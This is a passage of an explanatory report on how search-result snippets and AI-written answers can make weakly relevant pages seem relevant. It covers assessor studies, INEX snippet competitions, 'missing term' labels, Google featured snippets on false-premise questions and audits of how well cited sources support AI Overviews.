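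Having different people rate the snippet and the page would have added noise, because assessors disagreed with each other. Kazai and colleagues measured agreement between assessors with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.44 for snippet ratings and 0.53 for ratings made after seeing the page. With agreement that low, one person's snippet rating would often differ from another's page rating even if the snippet were a perfect guide to the page. Demeester and colleagues' separate judgements are more prone to this noise, although they are less prone to anchoring.

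### When assessors overrated a result

Kazai and colleagues fitted a statistical model to see which results people misjudged. The model adds together a separate curve for each feature of the query or page.

| Feature | Tended to overrate | Tended to underrate |
|---|---|---|
| Query length | Long | Short |
| Query popularity | Rare | Common |
| Purpose of query | Other queries | Finding a particular site |
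| Query phrased as a question | | Yes |
| Snippet length | Long | Short |
| Page length | Short | Long |

The result for query length fits the idea that summaries hide mismatch by omission. A long query sets more conditions, and a snippet can match most of them while leaving out the one the page doesn't meet. The melatonin query, for example, names a drug, a condition and a group of patients.

That query is also a question, though, and questions had the opposite effect, with people tending to underrate the results. Whether the query was a question was the model's most important predictor of how ratings would change. Kazai and colleagues take the underrating to mean that the summaries failed to convince people that the page answered their question. The study doesn't report long questions separately, so it is unclear whether overrating or underrating is the greater risk for someone who types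 a full research question.

Longer snippets went with more overrating, but Kazai and colleagues didn't compare snippets of different lengths for the same page. Bing may have produced longer snippets for certain kinds of page, and those pages may have been weaker. In the Yahoo survey, where editors controlled the text, Rose and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on how people perceived a result. The two findings are compatible, because a long snippet may look no more relevant than a short one and still lead to overrating if the page behind it is worse.

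### Words missing from the page

After each second rating, Kazai and colleagues asked assessors to highlight the text that explained why seeing the page had helped. In 72% of the overrated cases, assessors couldn't highlight anything and had to give a reason instead. In 76% of those cases, the reason was that the page lacked some of the query terms. Another 4% involved video or other non-text content, and 20% had other reasons.

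Missing query terms explain about 55% of all the overrated results (72% × 76%), or about 8 of every 100 results in the study.

This is the best evidence so far that omission matters in practice. When a snippet is missing a query term, the reader can't tell whether the page lacks it too or the snippet left it out. In these cases, people seem to have assumed the term was somewhere on the page. Kazai and colleagues suggest telling users which terms are missing.

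But the finding doesn't show that a neutral summary would have done better, since a neutral summary would often leave out the same word. It could still help by describing what the document does cover, as the neutral melatonin summary does by mentioning adult nurses.

For 78% of underrated results, assessors could point to the text that had changed their minds. In 40% of the remaining cases, they couldn't because of a video or other content that a text snippet can't convey.

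### A model as the reader

Kazai and colleagues ran a parallel test with a ranking model based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained one version on each page's address, title and snippet, and another on those plus text from the page. The second version's input was limited to 512 tokens, or a few hundred words, so it couldn't include all of a long page.

The extra text helped only a little. Kazai and colleagues scored the rankings against the ratings people gave after seeing the page. On a 100-point measure of ranking quality, the extra text raised the score for the top three results by about 0.8 points. It improved the ranking for 33% of queries and worsened it for 31%. For queries meant to find a particular site, it lowered the score by about 1.1 points on average.

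The human assessors' ratings and the model's rankings often moved in opposite directions once the page was available. With long snippets, people tended to lower their ratings, while the model tended to rank the page higher. With questions, people raised their ratings and the model ranked the page lower. Kazai and colleagues think the model may have treated the extra context in a long snippet as evidence of irrelevance, which the page text then offset.

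So evidence about human readers doesn't automatically apply to models that read snippets. We also can't infer much from BERT's behavior about current language models, which are far more capable and can read much longer documents.

### Relevant pages that look irrelevant

A summary can also make readers pass over a good document. That is a serious problem for a lawyer who has to find every document on a subject, but someone looking for one good answer may never notice.

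Missed documents also affect how researchers compare search engines, which Turpin, Scholer and colleagues studied in *Including summaries in system evaluation* (2009). Researchers usually grade the documents each engine returns and ignore the summaries. Suppose engine A returns five highly relevant documents and engine B returns four. If A's summaries make two of the five look irrelevant and B's make all four look good, A scores higher, but B's users find more relevant documents. According to Chuklin and de Rijke's *The Anatomy of Relevance* (2015), Turpin and colleagues simulated users who open a document only if its summary appeals to them, and this substantially changed the ranking of systems in one TREC web search competition. They concluded that evaluators should explicitly judge snippets as well as documents, according to *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023).

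The order doesn't always change. The five general search engines that Demeester and colleagues compare stay in the same order if we count only highly relevant pages with a Sure snippet, but the gaps between them narrow. Yahoo's lead over Bing shrinks from 16 pages per 100 results to 8, because more of Yahoo's highly relevant pages had unconvincing snippets.

Studies disagree about whether summaries make documents look more or less relevant overall. The assessors in He and colleagues' study accepted far more snippets than documents. But *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (2018) reports that Smucker and Jethani's reviewers were less likely to judge summaries relevant than documents.

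One possible explanation is that researchers ask raters different questions. Chuklin and de Rijke distinguish between whether a document matches the user's need, whether its snippet would make someone click, and whether the snippet is useful in itself. A rater might answer yes to the second question and no to the third for the melatonin snippet, which looks worth clicking but doesn't mention children. They warn that raters may confuse these questions. They also expect raters to undervalue snippets as sources of information unless someone explains why the "documents" are so short. Changing the wording of a question could therefore make raters look more lenient or stricter even if the summaries stay the same.

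### A neutral summary among the tailored ones

A competition run by INEX, a forum for testing search methods, did include a neutral summary. *Overview of the INEX 2011 Snippet Retrieval Track*, by Trappett, Geva and colleagues, compares 41 sets of Wikipedia results for 50 topics. Each article came with a snippet of up to 300 characters. Assessors read the top 100 snippets for a topic and decided which articles seemed relevant, and the organisers compared these decisions with existing judgements of the full articles.

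On average, the assessors recognised only 35% of the relevant articles, and at most 47% with any set of snippets. They wrongly accepted about 13% of the irrelevant ones. That gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.8, so the assessors were strict and not very good at telling relevant articles from irrelevant ones.

Most of the entries chose text to fit the query, but one from Queensland University of Technology used the first 300 characters of each article. It came fourth out of 41 with a score of 0.542, and the winner's score of 0.571 was not significantly better. Another Queensland entry used the same list of articles but picked the 300-character passage that most resembled the query. It came fifteenth with 0.512, significantly worse than the entry that used the opening characters. An entry from RMIT University, which ranked sentences by the query terms in them, came second with 0.551,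 but it was not significantly better than the opening-characters entry either.

In the Glasgow experiment, by contrast, tailored summaries easily beat the opening sentences. The kind of document may explain the difference, because a Wikipedia article usually begins by defining its subject, so its opening is more like an abstract than the opening of a news story is. However, the organisers compared 820 pairs of entries, so one significant difference between two of them is weak evidence. The Queensland method of matching passages to the query may also have been poor.

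The score depends on how strict the assessors were as well as how well they separated relevant from irrelevant articles. It is the square root of the product of recall and the share of irrelevant articles that the assessor rejected. At the average rates, it is about 0.55. If the assessors had kept the same d′ but become more lenient until c was zero, it would have risen to about 0.64. An entry could therefore score well because its snippets were better evidence or because they made cautious readers less strict.

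Separate error rates for each entry would show which it was, but the published ones are unreliable. They list a recall of zero for the fifth-place entry, which would have made its overall score zero too. The rates seem to be listed against the wrong entries.

In 2012, INEX asked assessors to judge the snippets first and then the full documents, as Kazai and colleagues did ten years later. It also reduced the number of snippets per topic from 100 to 20. INEX (2013) kept that order so that familiarity with the documents wouldn't influence the snippet judgements, but it compared those judgements with a consensus of all the document assessments. This made it less likely that one person's first impression from a snippet would also determine what counted as the right answer.

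## Two attempts to make snippets reveal weak relevance

INEX scored snippets by how well relevance judgements based on them matched judgements based on the full articles. According to He and colleagues, none of the 2011 entrants used that match when choosing which text to show. In December 2012, He and colleagues published a summariser that did. Nine years later, another team kept the snippet unchanged and added a list below it of what the document lacked.

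### Training on pairs of documents

Developers usually train query-biased summarisers on queries paired with relevant documents. For these documents, showing the passage that best matches the query is nearly always right. The training data doesn't include irrelevant documents, for which this would be wrong, so the summariser tends to make them look relevant too.

He and colleagues trained theirs on pairs of documents, one more relevant than the other. Let Rd(q, d) be the true relevance of document d to query q, and Rs(q, S) the perceived relevance of its snippet S. Their consistency condition applies to any pair in which d₁ is the better document, so that Rd(q, d₁) > Rd(q, d₂). The two snippets are consistent if and only if

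Rs(q, S₁) > Rs(q, S₂)

The training labels had four grades, so a pair with a weakly relevant page and a good one counts as much as a pair with a useless page and a good one. But the condition only concerns order, so two snippets can both make their pages look more relevant than they are and still satisfy it, as long as the better page's snippet looks more relevant. Someone who reads only one of them could still be misled.

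The aim is to find the summariser g that gets the largest expected share of pairs in the right order:

g* = arg max E[Rs(q, g(q, d₁)) > Rs(q, g(q, d₂)) | Rd(q, d₁) > Rd(q, d₂)]

Here g(q, d) is the snippet that g produces for document d. A count of wrong pairs doesn't show how wrong each one is, so He and colleagues used a loss that does:

L(g) = Σ ½ (max{0, Rs(q, g(q, d₂)) − Rs(q, g(q, d₁)) + σ})²

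The loss for a pair is zero if the better document's snippet scores at least σ higher for perceived relevance than the worse document's, with σ set to 0.01. If the better document's snippet scores 0.30 and the worse one's scores 0.50, the shortfall is 0.21 and the loss is about 0.022.

The summariser works by scoring every sentence and printing the highest-scoring ones up to a length limit. The score is a sum of contributions from many small decision trees, each of which sorts sentences by a few yes-or-no questions. Training starts with the same score for every sentence and runs for 200 rounds:

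1. Pick a query and two documents of unequal relevance, and make a snippet for each with the current scores.
2. If the better document's snippet looks more relevant, leave the scores alone.
3. If it doesn't, find a sentence in the better document that looks more relevant than the worse document's snippet. Mark that sentence for a higher score, and mark a sentence from the better document's current snippet for a lower one.
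4. In the worse document, find a sentence that looks less relevant than the better document's snippet. Mark it for a higher score, and mark a sentence from the worse document's current snippet for a lower one.
5. After 10,000 pairs, fit a new tree to all the marked changes and add a fifth of its output to the scores.

In steps 3 and 4, a sentence can move up only if it contains a query word. So training isn't designed to promote sentences unrelated to the query, even in a poor document.

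### Why the summariser needs to know about the whole document

A document's relevance isn't known at search time, so the summariser has to estimate it from features it can compute. He and colleagues used four groups of features. Three measure how well a sentence matches the query, how well it represents the document, and how much information it carries. The fourth measures how well the whole document matches the query, and includes BM25, a standard ranking formula based largely on how often the query words occur.

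Without the fourth group, a sentence about Discovery Channel stores would score about the same on a page of shop addresses as in a design firm's account of a rebranding job. The fourth group can't rank sentences within a document on its own, because its values are the same for all of them. But a decision tree can first split on how well the document matches the query, then favour sentences full of query words if the match is good and other sentences if it is poor. He and colleagues found that removing any of the four groups increased the loss, and they highlight the document's match to the query as something snippet generators should consider.

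This approach probably works better for off-topic pages than for weakly relevant ones. A page on the right topic may use the query words often without answering the question. It would then get a high BM25 score, which would do little to help the summariser distinguish it from a page that does answer the question.

### The human evaluation

He and colleagues trained the summariser on 50 web queries from TREC and tested it on 47 others, with up to 20 randomly chosen pages per query and 754 pages in all. They compared its snippets with those of a commercial search engine and with summaries of similar length from MEAD, a query-biased summariser. Two assessors judged from each snippet whether the page behind it could provide relevant information. They agreed 86.7% of the time, and a third assessor settled disagreements.

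| | Search engine | MEAD | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 41.2% | 50.6% | 53.1% |
| Recall | 60.5% | 53.9% | 59.6% |
| F1 (precision and recall combined) | 0.493 | 0.522 | 0.562 |
| Accuracy | 61.7% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
| Negative recall (irrelevant pages rejected) | 62.2% | 76.4% | 78.2% |
| Geometric mean of recall and negative recall | 0.613 | 0.642 | 0.676 |
| Separation (d′), calculated from the rates | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

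The new summariser's F1 was 14.0% higher than the search engine's and 7.7% higher than MEAD's. The rates also show that assessors were more lenient with the engine's snippets than with the other two kinds, and worse at using them to tell relevant pages from irrelevant ones. This is why they accepted 44.8% of the engine's snippets when only 30.8% of the pages were relevant.

But the new summariser's negative recall is inconsistent with its precision, accuracy and geometric mean, which all imply a figure of about 76.6%, almost the same as MEAD's. Converting the published rates into page counts makes the difference between the methods clearer. Of the 754 pages, about 232 were relevant and 522 were not.

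| Pages accepted from the snippet | Search engine | MEAD | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 140 | 126 | 138 |
| Not relevant | 198 | 123 | 122 |

Compared with the search engine, the new summariser avoided about 76 false positives and lost almost no relevant pages. Compared with MEAD, it led assessors to about 12 more relevant pages but produced almost as many false positives. He and colleagues mainly wanted to stop irrelevant pages from looking relevant, but the improvement over MEAD came from making relevant pages easier to recognise. They report no significance test for that improvement, which is small at 12 pages out of 232.

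Their two examples show the new summariser correcting one wrong rejection and one wrong acceptance. For the query "horse hooves", MEAD's summary of a page about cleaning hooves gave instructions for putting on a halter, and the assessors wrongly rejected the page. They accepted it when the new summariser chose the sentence "How To Clean Your Horses Hooves". For "discovery channel store", the new summariser's snippet was about profit margins and brands, and the assessors correctly rejected a page they had accepted based on the other two snippets.

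MEAD mainly picks sentences close to the centre of the document's content but also considers the query, so its summaries are partly neutral. They led to far fewer false positives than the search engine's snippets, but readers also missed some relevant pages. Including a document's main subject may therefore help readers spot a mismatch, though the engine's snippets differed in other ways too, including how they cut up sentences.

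### Word overlap in place of human judgement

The training loop needs a value for how relevant each snippet looks. Collecting human judgements for every possible snippet would be impractical, so He et al. used text similarity instead. Their measure gives a sentence a high score if it shares words with the query, and rare words count for more. They note that the method could also use human judgements, but leave this for future work.

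Shared words are a doubtful substitute, since Rose and colleagues' Yahoo survey found that repeating the query had no significant effect on how relevant a result seemed. They also don't capture what a sentence means. Suppose the report on the nurses' melatonin trial includes the sentence "trials of melatonin for jet lag have left out children". A reader would see at once that the paper doesn't answer a question about children. But the similarity measure would rate the sentence as highly relevant, and because the paper isn't relevant, training would tend to push the sentence out of the snippet.

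Its replacement might be the sentence that mentions 60 adult nurses, which would also expose the mismatch, or the one that gives the dose and the result without mentioning the patients, which would hide it. The two sentences get nearly the same similarity score because "melatonin" is the only query word in each.

### Results at INEX from 2011 to 2013

He et al. took their measure, the geometric mean of recall and negative recall, from INEX. Accuracy would be misleading when most documents are irrelevant, because an assessor who rejected everything would score well. The geometric mean is zero for that assessor and for one who accepts everything.

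In 2011 the best score was 0.571, and an entry made of the first 300 characters of each article came fourth. In 2012 INEX ranked 20 entries, and the best score rose to 0.612. *Refining Methodologies for the INEX 2013 Snippet Generation and Tweet Contextualization Tracks* (Crouch, Crouch and colleagues, 2013) describes how the winning system, from the University of Minnesota Duluth, broke each article into its smallest parts and ranked the sentences by how many different query terms they contained. An entry made of each article's first 180 characters came last.

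The organisers had changed the test in ways that could explain this fall from fourth place to last. They cut the maximum snippet length from 300 characters to 180. They also wrote 25 of the 35 topics to require more specific information than an article's first few paragraphs would usually contain, according to Geva, Kamps and Schenkel (2012), in *INEX’12 Workshop Pre-proceedings*. The assessment software also now showed the article's title beside every snippet.

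The good result for openings in 2011 may owe as much to the article's title as to the neutral text that followed it. Trotman and Crane report in *Snip!* that their entry that year, taken from each article's first paragraph, scored only 0.404 and came 37th out of 41. Unlike the opening that came fourth, it left out the title, and some of the first paragraphs were empty. Assessors in their group found snippets with titles easier to judge.

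The low score in 2012 doesn't mean that the openings were poor evidence, however.

| 2012 entry | Place | Score | Recall | Negative recall | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota Duluth's best | 1 | 0.612 | 51% | 85% | 1.0 |
| "SR2012-Baseline" | 8 | 0.543 | 46% | 95% | 1.6 |
| First 180 characters | 20 | 0.406 | 31% | 94% | 1.1 |

Assessors separated relevant from irrelevant articles (measured by d′) about as well with the openings as with the winning snippets. Accuracy was also similar, at 75.0% with the openings and 74.4% with the winning snippets. The difference was that assessors who saw the openings were much stricter about judging an article relevant. INEX averaged the scores for each topic, and a topic scored zero if the assessor recognised no relevant articles, however many irrelevant ones they rejected. The eighth-placed entry would have won easily if entries had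 been ranked by d′. These d′ values are rough because they come from rates averaged over topics.

In 2013 two groups submitted four entries between them, and the organisers added the first 180 characters again. Bellot, Doucet and colleagues, in *Report on INEX 2013*, give only preliminary results and no scores. Assessors spotted most irrelevant articles but missed over half of the relevant ones. (The report's preceding sentence has recall and negative recall the wrong way round.)

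The 2011 entries had the same weakness. Readers of short snippets from these Wikipedia articles were much more likely to overlook a relevant article than to accept an irrelevant one, so making weak documents look weaker would have solved the smaller problem.

### Listing what the document lacks

Sarwar, Moraes and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of Missing Concepts in Query-biased Summarization*, argue that summaries made of sentences that match the query become "advertisements" for their documents. They point to earlier studies in which people found longer snippets more useful but didn't make better decisions about what to click. They added a list of related concepts missing from the document, rather than more matching text.

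Their system takes the top search results for a query and collects words and phrases that occur near the query terms. It picks 20 that represent the topic well and tend to predict which other terms will appear. It then scores how prominent each one is in a document and lists the lowest-scoring ones as missing. For the query "airport security", one result was an article about President Clinton asking for money to fight terrorism. Below the snippet, the system listed these "potentially useful terms" as missing: metal detector, luggage, terminal, hijack and plane.

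Sarwar and colleagues tested the lists of missing terms on five topics from a TREC collection of news articles: airport security, wildlife extinction, piracy, tropical storms and curbing population growth. Each topic had ten documents, five of them relevant. Each crowd worker judged the ten summaries for one topic, with or without the lists. The workers rated relevance from 0 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings to yes or no. After the researchers excluded workers who were right 30% of the time or less, 85 remained, 41 without the lists and 44 with them.

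Averaged over the five topics, with each topic weighted equally, the results were:

| | Title and snippet | Title, snippet and missing terms |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents accepted | 43% | 38% |
| Non-relevant documents accepted | 38% | 33% |
| Accuracy | 52.3% | 52.6% |
| Separation (d′) | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Response bias (c; higher is stricter) | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Time for ten summaries | 395 seconds | 522 seconds |

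The lists reduced false positives, but they reduced correct acceptances by almost as much. People became stricter without getting noticeably better at telling relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Asking people to be more careful with ordinary snippets might have had the same effect. The lists also added about 13 seconds per summary.

Both groups did little better than guessing, which would give 50% on an even mix of relevant and non-relevant documents. The topics came from a set that search systems had handled badly. Sarwar and colleagues sometimes had to skip the top results to get five relevant and five non-relevant documents in a row. The tropical storms topic was so hard that only four workers without the lists passed the 30% cut-off. With so few readers and topics, the differences in the table could easily be due to chance. Sarwar and colleagues call the work a pilot study and say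 they can't conclude from these numbers whether the method is effective.

The design of the lists may explain why they made people stricter but no more discerning. For every topic, the published counts for the ten documents add up to 25 listings for the relevant documents and 25 for the others, an average of five "missing" terms per document in both groups. Readers therefore couldn't use the length of a list to judge relevance.

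The missing terms themselves often added little information. "Metal detector" was listed as missing from all five relevant articles on airport security and from four of the five non-relevant ones. "Terrorist" was listed for two relevant articles and no non-relevant ones. "Hijack" was more useful, listed for one relevant article and four non-relevant ones.

The lists seem to have worked better on some topics than others. On airport security, readers accepted 28% of the non-relevant articles without the lists and 14% with them, while correct acceptances fell from 56% to 46%. Separation between relevant and non-relevant articles therefore rose from about 0.7 to 1.0, though this could be chance.

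Sarwar and colleagues suggest that a list may help if it contains terms that readers care about. They had asked the group without the lists to pick out the snippet terms that helped them decide. On airport security, that group picked 83% of the terms in the other group's lists, and on piracy it picked 60%. Those two topics also had the largest gains in accuracy. On the other three, the overlap was between 33% and 44%, and accuracy fell on two and barely changed on the third. Five topics are too few to establish the explanation.

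### Labels for missing query words

A missing query word should be a better warning of weak relevance than a missing related term. An article can be entirely about airport security without mentioning luggage, but a paper that never mentions children is much less likely to answer a question about melatonin for children. In the Bing study, when assessors overrated a page and couldn't highlight any text to explain why, the most common reason they gave was that query words were missing.

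Google has labelled missing query words for years. According to RBA's *Google shows missing search terms* (2014), Google began routinely ignoring some search terms towards the end of 2011, and users had to open results to find out which ones lacked a word. In December 2013, some users began to see the missing words struck through under a result.

In June 2018 Google added a "Must include" link beside the missing word. According to Android Police (2018), the link repeats the search with quotation marks around that word. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Snippet Shows "Must Include" When Query Doesn't Match* (2018) reports that the link appeared on very specific searches, which are the most likely to include a condition that a page doesn't meet.

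Insisting on a word doesn't always improve the results. RBA's *Google offers to include missing search terms* (2018) describes a search in which some results lacked "eleonora", some lacked "tamar" and one lacked both. The link could require only one of the two words. Choosing "tamar" brought up 43,500 results, most totally irrelevant. Even if the new search is no better, the label could still help someone reject a bad result.

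The legal search service Lexis+ has a similar feature. It shows a "Missing" label below any case that lacks some of the search terms, and users can choose which terms to require. LexisNexis' *Knowledge & Research Consultant Research Tip* (2021) adds that a document without the label contains all the terms.

A snippet alone can't give this assurance, because it may leave out words that are on the page. Google's snippets can leave out even words the user put in quotation marks, according to Google's *How we're improving search results when you use quotes*. For example, a quoted word that appears only in a page's title link or address won't be in the snippet.

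For the melatonin trial, the label would work well if the paper never mentioned children or jet lag. The tailored summary would still leave out the nurses, but "Missing: children, jet lag" underneath would show the reader the mismatch. If the introduction included the sentence "parents often give children melatonin for jet lag", both terms would be in the text, so no label would appear, even if the summary was built from that marginal sentence.

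A label based on exact words can also warn readers off a relevant paper. A trial in "patients aged 6 to 12" is about children even if it never uses the word "children". Matching related words would avoid some of these false warnings but could fail to flag pages that differ from the question in an important way. Sanderson's summariser had that problem in 1998, when the related words it added to each query almost always matched something. Some newer systems that use language models return nothing, rather than a label, when a passage is useless for the question.

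There is little evidence on whether any of these labels improve people's judgements. Sarwar and colleagues describe their pilot as the first published results on showing what a document lacks, but it tested related concepts rather than query words. A direct test would show people the same snippets with and without the label, then compare their decisions with judgements of the full pages, including weakly relevant ones.

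Google also explains its results in an "About this result" panel, which users can open from a menu beside each result. Google's help page lists the statements that may appear in the panel's "Your search & this result" section, such as that the search terms, or related terms, appear in the result. According to the page, a search for "jogging shoes" may return pages that say "running" instead, and some results contain only some of the search terms. But the list includes no statement that a search term is missing.

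## Google's featured snippets and questions with false premises

A featured snippet is a passage from a web page that Google puts in a box, usually at the top of the results, with the passage above the link instead of below it. Google shows one when it thinks a short passage can give people the answer they want. Readers may take the passage as the answer and never open the page, so a mismatch with the question can do more harm here than in an ordinary result.

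### Reptiles, sundials and Snoopy

In a January 2018 post, Google acknowledged that searches for "are reptiles good pets" and "are reptiles bad pets" brought up featured snippets that contradicted each other. Google regards these as the same question about how reptiles rate as pets. But its systems sometimes favoured pages that agreed with the wording of the query, so each searcher got a page arguing for the view their query suggested.

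Each passage left out the case for the other side. If the page didn't contain that case, a neutral summary couldn't have supplied it. But the summary could have identified the page as one-sided, for example as an argument against keeping reptiles.

The second search was "How did the Romans tell time at night", and the featured snippet suggested sundials. The passage was about how Romans told time in general, not at night. Google showed this near-match because it had too little data to be confident of a more specific answer. Yet the page explained that Romans used water clocks at night. The snippet would have misled readers who didn't notice the mismatch, and might have led others to skip a page that had the right answer.

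Google defended near-matches by saying that people often open the source and find what they need. It was also considering a label above the snippet giving the question that the passage really answered, "How did Romans tell time?", which would have shown readers which condition was missing. But Google said it might not use the label more widely if tests found that people recognised near-matches without it.

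The third example comes from August 2022, when Google discussed the search "when did snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln". Snoopy is a cartoon beagle, so the question has a false premise and no date can answer it. According to Gizmodo, the featured snippet correctly gave the date and method of Lincoln's death but left out the fact that Snoopy wasn't involved.

Simple word matching shows how this can happen, although Google's systems are far more complex. In Tombros and Sanderson's formula, a sentence saying that Abraham Lincoln was assassinated in April 1865 contains three of the four query terms and scores 3²/4, or 2.25. It lacks only "Snoopy", the term that makes the question absurd. A neutral summary of a page about the assassination would probably expose the mistake by naming the killer, John Wilkes Booth. A "Missing: snoopy" label would also expose it.

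### What Google changed and what it didn't publish

In the 2022 post, Google said it had trained its systems to detect false premises, which cut the number of featured snippets in such cases by 40%. It had also started checking the callout, the words in large type above a featured snippet, against other high-quality sources. When it had little confidence in the results as a whole, it would now show the notice "It looks like there aren't many great results for this search".

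Checking the callout against other sources wouldn't have helped with the question of when Snoopy assassinated Lincoln, because good sources agree on the date of Lincoln's death. The notice applies to the whole page of results, so it can't show what a particular passage lacks. Only the false-premise detector directly addresses a mismatch between the question and the passage.

The 40% reduction is hard to interpret because Google didn't publish how many false-premise questions it tested, how often they had brought up a featured snippet before, or how often the detector removed snippets from sound questions. For example, a 40% reduction could mean that snippets used to appear for 50 of every 100 false-premise questions and now appear for 30. Google would just be showing fewer snippets overall if the rate for sound questions had also fallen from 50 to 30. If that rate had stayed at 50, the system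 would now be distinguishing between the two kinds of question, with a d′ of about 0.5.

A system that checks a question's assumptions can wrongly flag true ones as false. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that weak checks make systems worse at answering questions in general.

The 2018 post cited a finding by the firm Stone Temple that featured snippets and related formats were 97.4% accurate. But the post doesn't explain whether a true passage that missed part of the question, like the one about sundials, counted as accurate.

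### The same questions with AI-written answers

AI Overviews, which Google launched in the US in May 2024, are answers that a language model writes from several web pages, with links to those pages. For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 searches about baby care and pregnancy in April 2025. An AI Overview appeared for 84% of them and a featured snippet for 33%.

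Part of this audit tested the reptile problem, in which the answer follows the slant of the question. Hu and colleagues worded each of 157 yes-or-no questions in three ways, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?" For 118 of the questions, all three versions produced an AI Overview. Raters judged whether each overview dwelt mainly on benefits or harms, and the study found no evidence that this followed the question's slant. Only eight questions produced a featured snippet for all three versions, too few to tell whether Google had fixed the problem in snippets.

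However, the two formats gave inconsistent answers on 32% of the 322 results pages that had both. Most of the conflicts were over numbers, such as ages or durations, and only about 2% of the pairs were direct opposites. When Hu and colleagues compared only the text that Google had highlighted, the share of inconsistent pairs rose to 41%. This may be because shorter extracts leave out conditions that might reconcile the two answers, but the audit didn't test that explanation.

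Google also seems to hold back some poor answers. Hu and colleagues found 157 AI Overviews that Google had hidden from users but left in the code of its results pages. About 16% of these had low relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones.

None of this tests questions like the one about Snoopy, and the closest evidence comes from models outside Google's product. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models questions such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", with and without a search tool. A model passed if it declined to answer directly, for example by pointing out the false premise. On average, models passed on 69.6% of the false-premise questions without search and 60.7% with it.

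The pass rate of one small model, Hermes3-3B, fell from 83% to 34%, which accounts for more than half of that drop. The other eight models fell from about 68% to 64% on average, though two improved slightly. All nine are well behind today's best models, but the experiment still points to a plausible cause. Models did better when the search results directly contradicted the premise, but an article about tigers may never mention that they don't lay eggs.

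How firmly a question assumes something may also matter. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) cites a 2024 study of health questions in which firmer assumptions made models more likely to agree with false claims.

### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A featured snippet copies its words from a page, but an AI Overview can add claims that none of its sources contain. Three audits measured how often this happens: *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), and *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026).

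| Audit | Type of question | AI Overviews | Claims checked | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 7,491 | 98,020 | 89% |
| Webb | Hard factual questions | 1,609 | 4,876 | 67% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | 3,474 | 12,175 | 47% (57% after correction) |

In Xu and colleagues' audit, the cited pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about another 1.4%. One AI Overview said Artemis II orbits the Moon, although a cited source explained that the mission would only loop around it. The 11% total is probably too high because the checker couldn't read social media posts and some weather pages had changed by the time it read them. If the unread posts supported every claim they might have supported, the total would fall to about 5.3%.

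Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support in September 2026. One parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview's advice to keep the child awake appeared in none of the cited pages. A further 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

Two differences may explain much of the gap between these audits. Agnoli and colleagues' questions were longer and more complex, with a median of 31 words, and support was lower for complex questions than for simple ones. Their automatic checker was also too strict. It rated 54% of a sample of 100 statements as supported, while human coders rated 67% as supported. The estimate corrected for this is 57%, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%.

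Webb's figures come from Oumi, a company that sells tools for building models like the one it used as a checker. Oumi did the audit for the *New York Times* and found that accuracy was 85% in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, according to the *Times* report carried by the Miami Herald. But only 39% of the AI Overviews were both correct and fully supported. Oumi compared the claims only with the passages Google linked to, so it may have missed support elsewhere on those pages. Google objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong.

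Answers can become more accurate while their sources support them less well. On 158 questions that Oumi ran before and after Google upgraded the underlying model, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the sources supported an answer and how well it met criteria written by physicians.

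Like the melatonin summary, the Snoopy and sundial passages would pass a check for support. Agnoli and colleagues' physician criteria are more informative about omission. On these criteria, the AI Overviews earned 54% of the available points for accuracy but only 22% for completeness, and 89% of the accuracy points they lost were for missing content rather than stated errors. But the criteria describe what a good answer should include, so the scores don't show whether the cited pages contained the missing information.

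### How often people open the sources

Google's defence of near-matches depends on people opening the page, but they rarely do when the results include an AI Overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyse the same data more fully in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. The data cover 68,879 different searches.

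People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% may be a little low, because the researchers recorded only the first three sources in each AI Overview. They also reloaded the results pages in April, so some may have differed from what people saw in March. They counted a session as over once someone had left the browser for five seconds, though some of those people may have come straight back. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for query length and form, but searches that produce AI Overviews may differ in other ways.

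*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,065 people installed a browser extension that hid AI Overviews from some of them for two weeks. On searches that would normally produce an AI Overview, people who could see it clicked through to 0.38 outside pages per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't. They clicked on no outside pages in 72% of searches with AI Overviews and 54% without. The whole effect came from searches where the AI Overview was at the top of the page. A later abstract by Agarwal (2026) revises the drop in clicks from 38% to 39.8%.

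The 1998 Glasgow experiment found a similar pattern, with readers of tailored summaries opening far fewer full articles.

### When no click means success

People may click less because the answer they saw was enough. Someone who asks when Lincoln died needs only a date. Search researchers call this "good abandonment", and Agarwal and Sen's survey is consistent with it. People who saw AI Overviews clicked less but were just as satisfied with Google as people who didn't see them, and rated the quality of information and ease of finding it about the same. But a person who believes a wrong answer can also be satisfied, and the survey's questions were about Google in general rather than particular answers.

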